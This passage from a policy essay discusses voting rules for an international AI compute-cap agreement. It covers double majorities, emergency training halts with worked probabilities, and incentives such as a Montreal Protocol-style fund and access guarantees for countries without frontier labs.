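Only the double majority stops either bloc from deciding alone. It also makes blocking easy, because five hosts or 14 non-hosts can defeat any proposal. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, a majority of hosts would require both, so each would have a veto. Including countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would prevent this.

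Requiring both blocs to approve a proposal would slow decisions. Suppose each bloc has an even chance of supporting a disputed proposal at any meeting, independently of the other and of earlier votes. Approval would take two meetings on average if only one bloc had to agree, and four if both had to agree at the same meeting. If they met every two months, that would be eight months instead of four. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best model would gain about nine points before approval, instead of about five.

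Emergencies need a faster procedure. The agreement's technical staff could halt training above a certain size for 45 days, with a vote every 15 days on whether to continue. On the same assumptions, the blocs would fail to agree in all three votes 42% of the time, and the halt would lapse. If either bloc could extend the halt once by another 45 days, and did so, the chance of a lapse would fall to 18%. The halt should still lapse eventually, because otherwise either bloc could keep it in place indefinitely by refusing to vote for a restart.

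The agreement should leave decisions about particular models to national regulators. If foreign governments could vote on one American company's product, rival countries would be voting on a competitor's product, and the United States would probably not join. A cap on training, however, applies to every country, so it is fairer for every country to have a say in it.

### Incentives for countries without a frontier laboratory

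A country with no frontier developer gains some safety from a slowdown, since a disaster could easily cross its borders. It would get this benefit without joining, so it needs other reasons to accept inspections. If it joined, Scher and colleagues' cap would prevent it from ever training a model equal to DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, although China could go on using the one it has. A university with 20 H100s would have to move some of them to a monitored site. Countries that missed the first decade of the technology might reasonably see the cap as a way to keep them out.

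The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar complaint by creating a fund, financed by richer countries, to help developing countries switch to new chemicals, and by generally giving them ten more years to comply. The fund's committee has seven members from each group, so the donors don't control it alone. An AI agreement could use the same structure to pay for computing time, local safety testing and repairs to vulnerable software.

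Many of these countries would value guaranteed access more than money. Host countries could promise that no order would cut off foreign users alone unless the danger came from those users. They could also promise hospitals and other essential services 30 days to switch to another model, except in an emergency, and let a foreign government ask for a review on its users' behalf. A host would give up some freedom to act, but other countries would have less reason to build their own frontier models in case they were cut off.
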